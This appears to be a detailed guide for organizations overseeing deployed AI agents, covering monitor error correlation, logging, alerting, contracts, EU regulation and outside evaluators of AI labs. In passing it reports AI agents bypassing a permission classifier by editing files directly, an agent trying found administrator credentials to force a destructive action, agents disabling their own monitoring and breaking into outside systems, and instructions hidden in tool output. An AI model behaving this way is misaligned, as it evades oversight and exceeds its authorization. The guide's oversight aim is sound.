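A monitor from another company avoids self-review, but it can still share the agent's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Other things being equal, coming from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points on those questions and seven on another set. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

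More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Across all the leading models in the study, models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Google models did.

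The study estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with a formula:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. For the three leading models, the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. A panel of ten judges built from five smaller models came to about 3.5. The formula measures how much separate evidence the votes contain, not how often the panel is right.

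Mixing leading and smaller models gave the most independent evidence, with a correlation of only 0.07 between their errors. On one set of questions, though, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The mixed panel did better on a second set. An additional judge with independent errors adds little if it is often wrong. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) similarly found, across 24 AI monitors, that a monitor's skill mattered but a different origin brought no detectable benefit.

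Even a different type of AI may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that two judges of another kind, called decision models, erred in many of the same places as language models. Most of this research used exam questions or ratings of text rather than agents' actions, so a buyer can't assume that two monitors will share errors to the degree found in these studies and has to measure the overlap on its own cases.

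### Measuring independence

Ghanem proposes a way to do so. A common standard for checking software treats a checker as independent if it has separate technical staff, managers and funding. Ghanem argues that this is no longer enough, because two separate organizations may use the same model or models trained on much the same data. The article therefore defines independence as a ratio:

miss rate on the agent's own harmful actions / miss rate on harmful actions from elsewhere

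A ratio of 1 means the monitor finds the agent's mistakes as easily as anyone else's. A ratio above 1 suggests the monitor and the agent share blind spots.

Suppose the insurer plants 60 harmful actions that its staff invented, and the monitor misses six, or 10%. The insurer then replays 60 harmful actions that the agent took in past work or in a sealed copy, and the monitor misses 12, or 20%, so the ratio is 2. The invented cases alone would have led the insurer to expect the monitor to miss five of the 50 harmful actions each month, when it misses ten.

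Estimating the ratio precisely takes more cases than estimating a miss rate. With 60 cases of each kind, a measured ratio of 2 could reflect a true value from about 0.8 to 5, so there may be no shared blind spot. With 240 of each, the range narrows to roughly 1.3 to 3.2.

A high ratio can also mean that the agent's real mistakes are subtler than the ones staff invented. To check, the insurer can ask an experienced supervisor to judge how hard the mistakes in each set are to spot, without seeing the monitor's scores. If the supervisor finds both sets equally easy, a shared blind spot becomes the more likely explanation.

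Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of fault and recalculating it after every change to either model. The article describes a method but reports no experiment. For most buyers, the miss rate on the agent's own harmful actions is the more urgent number. The ratio becomes useful when they are deciding whether a different monitor would do better.

### When another check adds information

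Staff can estimate how much a second provider's monitor would add by running it on the seeded cases that the first monitor missed, and on some harmless cases to count its false alarms. If the first monitor misses 20% of seeded cases, 300 of them will produce about 60 misses, which is enough for a rough answer.

Suppose the insurer's candidate monitor also misses 20% of harmful actions overall. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's, it would catch eight of the ten harmful actions the first monitor misses each month. If it caught only 30% of them, it would catch three. Either way, it may raise another 960 false alarms a month, which would take up to 80 hours to review. Catching eight more harmful actions may well justify that work, but catching three would do so only if they were serious.

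Giving a monitor different information may help more than switching to another provider's monitor. Claude Code's monitor does not read what the agent's tools return, which protects it from instructions hidden there. But a command to cancel job 4812 looks harmless unless the monitor can see from an earlier list that the job belongs to someone else. Yang and colleagues tested nine models as monitors in the same setup. When the rules were explicit, showing the monitors what the tools had returned cut their misses on such cancellations from 60% to 4%. When the rules were missing, it did not reduce misses overall. A second monitor that reads tool results could add a lot even if it came from the same provider, though it would need its own protection against hidden instructions.

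A fixed rule is ordinary software that refuses any action failing a stated condition. It does not share a language model's mistakes, and an agent cannot persuade it to make an exception. In an experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a fixed gate refused one agent's destructive request seven times, even though the agent tried different credentials, including an administrator's it had found in a backup file. AI monitors can be less strict. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, Codex's monitor judged that the user had probably not authorized 76 of 84 forbidden actions, but it still approved 16 of them, nearly always on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

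A fixed rule covers only what its author thought of, and it has to apply at the point where the action takes effect. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, agents that could not find the usual command often edited the underlying file instead, bypassing the classifier. If the insurer decides that a broker's email is not proof of cover, it should build that rule into its payment system. The system would refuse any claim without an active policy in the database, however the agent submitted it. Such a rule cannot catch a false statement in a letter to a customer, such as a claim that the policy excludes storm damage. To catch those errors, the insurer needs a monitor that can read both the letter and the policy, and a set of letters with planted errors to measure how often the monitor misses them.

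## Keeping control of records, alerts and the right to leave

To test a monitor or dispute an agent's action, an organization needs records it can read without the provider's help. It also needs to hear about harm in time to act, and to be able to switch suppliers if the provider's tools work poorly.

### What a usable log contains

A usable log lets someone who wasn't there work out what an agent read, what it did, who authorized it and what effect it had. In the withdrawal exercise, the invented insurer's staff could not explain three payments because their copy of the log left out the documents the agent had read. Other organizations could easily have the same gap, because some logging software omits the text of such documents by default.

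OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does, so that one company's tools can read another's records. Its basic record, called a span, covers one operation, such as a call to a model. Each span has a start time, an end time and named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the fields for agents. The most revealing fields are "opt-in", so software leaves them out unless someone turns them on.

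| What to record | What staff can learn from it | Status in OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's name and version, and a number for the conversation | Which agent acted, and in which run | Expected when available |
| Model requested and model that answered | Whether the model has changed | Expected and recommended, respectively |
| Instructions and list of available tools | What the agent was supposed to do, and what it could do | Opt-in |
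| Messages, including tool calls and their results | What the agent read and tried to do | Opt-in |
| Person or rule that approved the action | Who authorized it | No field listed for agents, so the organization has to add one |
| Effect in the bank, database or mail server | Whether the action really happened | Comes from those systems, not the agent |

It is reasonable for software to omit the text, because it often contains personal information. A full log of the insurer's agents would hold thousands of medical records. The insurer should restrict access to the log and delete the documents sooner than the rest of the entry. But if it never records the documents, it cannot investigate an instruction hidden in them.

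Two common ways of saving storage can make a log useless for oversight. Some software shortens long messages, and the missing part may contain the attack. Other software keeps only a sample of tasks. That is usually enough to find out why a program is slow, but if the insurer kept a random 10%, it would have records of only about five of the 50 seriously harmful tasks each month.

In OpenTelemetry's example of the two model fields, software requests "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". If the second name changes, staff know to rerun their seeded cases. This check can miss changes, since a provider could change the software around a model without renaming it.

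### Why one copy is not enough

The insurer can make its own copy by sending every tool call through a gateway, a program it runs between its agents and its other systems. The gateway records each call before passing it on. The provider's copy is still worth having because it may include the monitor's scores, summaries of the agent's reasoning, and actions taken on the provider's servers, such as web searches.

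Comparing the copies can reveal problems that neither would show alone. If the bank's records show a payment from the agent's account that the gateway never recorded, the agent may have found another route to the bank, or someone else may be using its account. If the provider's log lacks a call that the gateway recorded, staff should find out what else is missing from the log.

An organization should keep these records and its alerts where its agents cannot change them or switch them off. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its own agents had weakened some of its internal monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). If the logging code is part of a program that an agent may edit, the agent can remove it, even without bad intent. The gateway should run under an account the agent cannot use, and the storage behind it should accept new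 entries but refuse changes and deletions.

The insurer can also make tampering visible. For each entry, software computes a short fingerprint called a hash from the entry and the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is a standard hash function, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data that produces the same hash. Changing an old entry changes every hash after it. Someone who controlled the whole log could recompute them all, so the insurer might send the day's last hash to its outside auditor every night. This protects entries once they are written, but it cannot show that the software recorded everything.

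### What open formats solve

A company that stores its logs in an open format can try another monitor without rebuilding its records. Some providers' products already support this. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, says Claude Code can send its records using OpenTelemetry's protocol. It also says customers can rename fields that don't match OpenTelemetry's conventions before storing them.

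The conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, one version replaced the field naming the AI system with a field naming the provider. An alert that searched for the old name would find nothing in records using the new one, so it would look as if nothing had gone wrong. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing logging software not to switch versions by default, which prevents some unexpected changes but means two products may use different names for the same thing.

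In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository so they could develop faster. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they had no official release there by August 21. A company has little to gain by waiting for one, since it can translate old records later but cannot recover records it never made. It should store the conventions' version number with each record and check after every upgrade that a test alert still arrives.

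No format can record information that the provider doesn't share. Greptime notes that a recent version added reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working through a problem. Customers can use this to record how much the model reasoned in a standard way, but not what it wrote. The provider may withhold the full reasoning, the instructions behind a hosted monitor and the model's internal activity.

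The insurer's log might therefore show that an agent read a broker's email and then paid a claim, but not whether it paid because of the email. To find out, staff can replay the task several times with and without the email in a sealed copy of the system. If the agent pays about as often without it, the email probably wasn't the reason.

### Who hears an alert, and how soon

The insurer's bank sends payments every hour, so the insurer gave its staff an hour to stop an agent. That is too long, because an agent can make a payment at any point in the hour. If staff took 40 minutes to respond to an alert and stop the agent, about two-thirds of harmful payments would already have left the bank. The insurer needs its payment system to hold every flagged payment automatically until a supervisor releases it. Staff would still have to stop the agent quickly, because the insurer's agents would complete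 about 90 more tasks in those 40 minutes.

The monitor flags about 33 tasks a day, and all but one or two are false alarms. If each one woke somebody up, staff would soon start ignoring them. The insurer should sort alerts by how much harm the action could do and how hard it would be to reverse, not only by the monitor's score. Its plan might look like this:

| Event | Who hears first | Time limit | Who hears next |
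|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags a payment, which the payment system holds | Duty supervisor, in the work queue | Decide within one working day | Nobody, unless the payment proves harmful |
| An agent sends medical records to the wrong person | Duty supervisor and privacy officer, by phone | Stop the agent within 15 minutes | The customer and the regulator, as the law requires |
| Several agents make the same harmful mistake | Duty supervisor, by phone | Stop those agents within 15 minutes | Head of claims within an hour, and the provider the same day |
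| Log entries or test alerts stop arriving | On-call engineer, by phone | Pause the agents within 15 minutes | The provider, immediately |

If the first person called about an alert doesn't answer within five minutes, the system should call a second and then a third. Each of them needs the authority and technical access to stop the agent without asking anyone, because a mistaken stop usually causes only a delay. Restarting the agent should require more people, such as the head of claims and a compliance officer. Where a sudden stop could hurt someone, as in a hospital, staff need a practiced way to do the agent's work by hand.

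If the insurer needs the provider's help, it should tell the provider early, but it should first secure its own copy of the records. It should tell affected customers as soon as they could use the information to protect themselves or dispute a decision. If an agent wrongly told a customer that their policy excludes storm damage, the customer may be about to pay for a new roof, so correcting the insurer's own file is not enough. The law may also set a deadline. Under EU data protection law, for instance, an organization generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

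### Alerts that reach the wrong people

Suppose the provider's monitor stops working at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The provider's engineers get an alert and start fixing it. The purchasing manager who signed the insurer's contract gets the customer notice, but doesn't read it until 9 a.m. on Monday. By then the insurer's agents have done about 8,750 tasks without a monitor, and four or five of those tasks were probably seriously harmful. The dashboard shows no alerts, just as it would if the monitor had been working and found no problems.

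The insurer could detect such a failure by sending the monitor a seeded case every hour. If the alert doesn't reach the insurer's own phone system within a few minutes, that system calls the on-call engineer. This tests the whole route from the monitor to the phone. The seeded cases should be ones the monitor reliably catches, or staff will mistake an ordinary miss for a breakdown.

An alert may also reach someone who cannot act on it. A night reviewer might see within a minute that an agent is paying a fraudster, but have to persuade a manager whose targets depend on the agent's output before stopping it. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that an organizational chart doesn't prove that anyone oversees an AI system. It looks for a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, a route for escalation and a record of what happens when the system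 behaves abnormally. A drill in which the night reviewer actually stops an agent would be better evidence than any of these on paper.

### What to put in the contract

The insurer can keep its own log without asking anyone, but it needs the provider's agreement to get continuous access to the full record of its agents, including the monitor's scores and the monitor version that produced each one. It should ask for this access. A right to request extracts is much weaker, because staff have to know that something is wrong before they ask.

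The insurer also needs explicit permission to test. Planted attacks can look like real ones, so the provider's security systems might suspend the insurer's account during a test. The contract should specify a test account, or at least a person who can lift a suspension. The insurer should be free to show the results to its auditors and regulators and to publish them, though the provider can reasonably ask for time to fix a security flaw before the insurer publishes the details.

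The provider should give notice of changes to the monitor and its thresholds as well as to the model. For planned changes, two weeks' notice might be enough if the insurer can stay on the old version while it reruns its seeded cases. A fix for an attack already in progress can't wait, so the insurer could accept notice within a day. Incident notices should go to the duty phone. They should cover monitor failures and faults that the provider discovers through other customers, which it can describe without naming anyone.

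Finally, the insurer should be able to export its records when it leaves, along with its test cases, past results, settings and reviewers' decisions on disputed flags. Staff should try the export once a year and load the exported data into another product. If the export fails, leaving will be harder than the contract suggests.

OpenAI and Anthropic already do some of these things. The table compares their public records, which are not contractual promises to a particular customer.

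| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Log access | The Agents SDK records each run and sends the trace to OpenAI's dashboard by default | Claude Code can send records to the customer's own system in an open format |
| Testing and publication | Yang and colleagues tested the monitor in Codex and published its miss rates | Yang and colleagues did the same for Claude Code |
| Notice of changes | Gave customers almost six months' notice that Evals would close | Promised to notify enterprise administrators before making auto mode their default |
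| Incident notice | Disclosed publicly that its agents had broken into outside systems | Disclosed publicly four incidents involving its own models |
| Export on exit | Told Evals customers to recreate their tests by hand, though the replacement keeps tests in portable files | Records sent to a customer's own system stay there, but permission rules use Claude Code's own format |

Both companies publicly disclosed serious problems in their own testing in their incident reports, but a customer needs a contract that requires the provider to tell it promptly about problems that affect its agents. Before signing, the customer should check each row against the actual agreement, including any clause that lets the provider change the terms later.

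A small company may be unable to change a provider's standard contract. It can still keep its own copy of the log, avoid long commitments and choose products that export records in an open format.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act will legally require some of these practices, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, or if its use is on a list that includes assessing people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits. The Act's terms also differ from those common in the AI industry. The "provider" is the company that provides the finished AI system, which may not be the company that made the general-purpose model, and the "deployer" is the organization using the system.

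The high-risk rules do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment postponed them when it took effect on July 27, 2026. The European Union moved the date for the listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the date for products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Its reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendment did not change the text of Articles 14 and 26, the main articles on human oversight.

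Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice unexpected behavior, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the regulator. The deployer must also tell people when it uses a system on the list to make or help make decisions about them.

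The disability benefits agency in the earlier example would have to meet these duties. The insurer probably would not have to meet them for its claims agents, because the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but does not mention paying claims. If they operate in the EU, both must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, as must other organizations that use it, though under the Act's wording since July they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

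Article 26 sets a weak record-keeping duty. Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so an agency that leaves every log with its supplier may have nothing it is obliged to keep. Disputes over benefits can also last much longer than six months. An agency that wants to explain its decisions needs to set a longer period and obtain the logs by contract.

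### Rules for banks and government buyers

EU banks, insurers and other financial firms already face stricter rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The act covers the IT services they buy, which would normally include a hosted agent or monitor. The firm remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations. Its contracts must cover termination, the return of data and help with incidents. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also provide for audits, an exit plan and notice of developments that could seriously affect the service. An EU insurer therefore has a legal basis for requesting much of what this section recommends.

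Financial regulators call a firm an "empty shell" if it has outsourced so much that it lacks substance. The law firm TLT reports that draft guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA) would forbid this and keep firms fully responsible for outsourced work. The guidelines would replace the EBA's 2019 outsourcing rules but leave IT services to DORA. In February, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) expected the final version by April, with a possible delay, and said firms would then probably have two years to adapt.

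The boundary between the two sets of rules can be unclear. A bank might hire a company to investigate suspicious payments, and that company might do most of the work with AI agents. According to PayTechLaw's *From Outsourcing to Third Party Arrangements*, the draft would leave the bank to decide which rules apply, based on how important the IT is to the service. Under either set of rules the bank stays responsible for the result, so it needs someone who can judge the company's work.

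In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to ask vendors for evidence of how they had built and tested a model, and to compare its results with the bank's own outcomes. If a vendor would not reveal its code, the regulators suggested relying more on testing how the model responds to different inputs and comparing it with other models. They also advised banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible in case the contract ended. The guidance predates AI agents by more than a decade, so a bank should check which version its examiners use now and whether it covers agents.

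The White House budget office gave federal agencies similar advice about buying AI in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-22. The office told them to guard against lock-in, for example by making sure they can move their data to another supplier, and to arrange continued testing. It also called for vendors to notify agencies before adding new AI features to a product. The memorandum doesn't bind private companies, but they can draw contract terms from it. Federal buyers should check for later memoranda, since each administration can rewrite these rules.

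### Duties without information

The organization running an agent often has to oversee it without knowing much about the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this a "many-hands problem". The company that made the model knows how it fails, the company that built the agent knows its tools and instructions, and the organization using the agent knows what harm looks like in its own work, but none of them sees the whole risk. Some companies that supply the agent's tools have few duties under the AI Act.

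Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 requires system providers to explain an agent's limits and failures, but that the Act doesn't require model makers to give system providers enough information to do so. This also affects deployers, who rely on the system provider's instructions.

They also argue that deployers need not carry out the oversight measures that providers specify, but this reading is open to challenge. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and protects their freedom to organize their own resources when "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". This wording seems to imply that deployers will implement the measures in some form. Since the rules don't apply yet, no regulator or court has had to settle the question.

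The July amendment should give some companies better access to information once the high-risk rules apply. A company that sells a high-risk system will then need a written agreement with its model supplier about the information and technical access it needs. The organization that buys the finished system will not be a party to that agreement, so it should ask the seller what the model supplier discloses and how much of that the seller will pass on.

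An organization may become a provider if it takes a general-purpose agent and changes its intended purpose to a high-risk one. Under the same postponed rules, the original provider will have to supply documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A public agency that ignores such a restriction could take on a provider's legal duties without any right to the original provider's help. Gardhouse and colleagues note that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a disclaimer alone would not keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if the provider's other materials pointed to such uses. This limits providers' ability to avoid the rules through disclaimers, but customers would still lack the information they need.

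Moving all the responsibility to model makers would not solve the problem either. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that a model maker cannot foresee every risk that arises when someone connects the model to particular tools and data. The benefits agency can reasonably be held responsible for spotting a wrongful refusal, but it can't know that the model tends to misread a certain kind of medical report unless someone tells it or it finds out through its own tests.

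Before the agency deploys the agent, it should list the oversight duties it cannot perform without outside information, and get that information in writing. If the supplier refuses, the agency can limit the agent to tasks where the agency's own records and staff are enough to catch a mistake, such as sorting applications that a caseworker will then read in full.

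## Using outside evaluators for what a customer cannot test

Some of the information the benefits agency needs is too sensitive for a provider to share with customers. The agency can test how its agent reads medical reports, but it can't tell whether the provider's training rewarded honest work or fooling the grader. It also can't see how unreleased models behave when the provider's staff use them, or whether the provider's internal monitoring would detect harm done by one of them.

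Problems that begin inside the provider can later reach customers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, might try to corrupt its successor, which customers would then use. Apollo also argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it performs external evaluations, but no customer could have tested those agents.

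### What each level of access can establish

An outside evaluator can investigate on customers' behalf if the provider allows it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Obvious weaknesses and a rough idea of the model's abilities |
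| AL2, grey-box | Also give the model extra training and see some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word | Better estimates of the worst the model can do, including some behavior that prompts alone miss |
| AL3, white-box | Also inspect and change the model's internal activity, and read the provider's full test reports | The most accurate assessment of risk, including some hidden abilities and behavior |

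An ordinary customer has less access than an AL1 evaluator. The customer can test only the released model, usually with the provider's safety filters on, while the evaluator may get the model before release and without those filters.

Evaluators also need enough time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to the paper, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

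An evaluator has to examine the provider itself to find out whether its staff respond to alerts about a model, because even full access to the model can't show this. In an embedded assessment, evaluators typically work in the developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that inspectors of banks and nuclear plants already work on site.

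METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out the first such assessment of an AI company in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators could not query the model involved and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. In October, METR reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

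### The assessments OpenAI announced in November

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI named four organizations that would take part in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the organizations' work and some of the terms.

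| Evaluator | What it will examine | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity | Training runs, to find and fix problems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |
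| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, has only preliminary agreement |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |

OpenAI says the evaluators receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. These include unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

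Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the limits. Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their full reasoning. OpenAI approves which staff take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version.

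Customers will therefore not see what Transluce finds in the models that are hardest for them to learn about. However, Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions.

Apollo also accepted limits on what it can publish. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish something it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistaken remark, but it also lets the company delay or prevent publication of an accurate one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

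Critics told NPR that these arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators have narrow assignments, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

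The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the program, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the evaluators are credible. The limits matter more for some questions than for others. Transluce probably doesn't need to read Slack to judge whether a test of deception is well designed. But an evaluator needs employees to mention problems it wouldn't think to look for, so a report from this program that finds nothing wrong should reassure customers less than the same report from someone with an employee's access.

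### METR's reviews of Anthropic

So far, Anthropic has published more results from outside reviews. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that misalignment in its models is unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because of its models' limited capabilities rather than strong safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

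The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

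A customer can infer that outsiders who had read nonpublic material still thought the July models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but not that Anthropic's safeguards work well. The conclusion relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, so it becomes less useful with each more capable model. The review also provides little evidence about ordinary harm. The invented insurer's agents could take 50 seriously harmful actions every month even if the risk of a catastrophe were low.

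In an earlier review in March, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of catastrophe through misaligned actions. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. A customer that adopts a model on its release day does not have that evidence.

On October 15, five days before METR published its misalignment review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. The work for the misalignment review predates this arrangement, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more non-public information than that review did. METR could share its main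 conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR saw more in the later assessment, but readers could check less of its reasoning. They also have to accept METR's judgment on a point where it disagreed with Anthropic. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

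When the question is whether AI systems might escape human control, an outside evaluator's conclusion is closer to a well-informed second opinion than to a certificate. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring this risk. Companies don't yet make standard claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

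### Who pays the evaluators and who can end their access

A second opinion is less useful if the evaluator has reasons to please the company. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Apollo Research generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market fee. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Apollo staff with a financial interest in a company may not take part in its evaluation.

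These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts, but an evaluator that never accepts a conditional fee may still want next year's contract. Working for free doesn't solve this problem, because the evaluator still needs the company's permission. Transluce, for example, will need OpenAI's permission again for the second, broader assessment it plans in early 2027. AI companies choose who evaluates them, just as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the developers still choose the auditor.

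Some evaluators also have products to promote. Apollo advertises a monitoring product called Watcher, Transluce offers a tool called Docent for analyzing agents' behavior, and Goodfire will use its own platform at OpenAI. A company that sells monitoring tools benefits if readers conclude that the provider's monitors are weak. It might also soften its criticism of a provider that could become a large customer. An organization that considers buying an evaluator's monitor after reading its critical report should test that monitor with the same seeded cases as any other.

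Evaluators have a shared standard for disclosing conflicts of interest, AEF-1, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in it. Its checklist covers whether an evaluator's staff work for the provider at the time of the assessment, but not recent jobs or pending offers. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet METR could truthfully answer "No". Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, so readers could at least take the job talks into account. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

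Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so one of OpenAI's main rivals may own part of OpenAI's evaluator. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

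Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

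METR has nonetheless published unwelcome findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is better evidence of independence than a conflict policy. But it still relies on the company's consent and lacks the legal authority of supervisors who work inside a bank. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious unresolved problems to the company's board, and eventually to a government body if the company still does not act. Until evaluators can do this, a customer should check whether a company has stopped publishing outside reviews and, if so, ask why.

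### Using a report to decide what to test

Suppose the invented insurer's agents run on a Claude model and its compliance officer wants to use METR's October review. The officer should first check how far the review covers the insurer's own use of the model. Much of the Anthropic report's argument about preventing harm concerns Anthropic's internal use of its models. The report covers customer use in a separate claim, and its detailed monitoring appendix describes the internal system, not the monitor the insurer bought.

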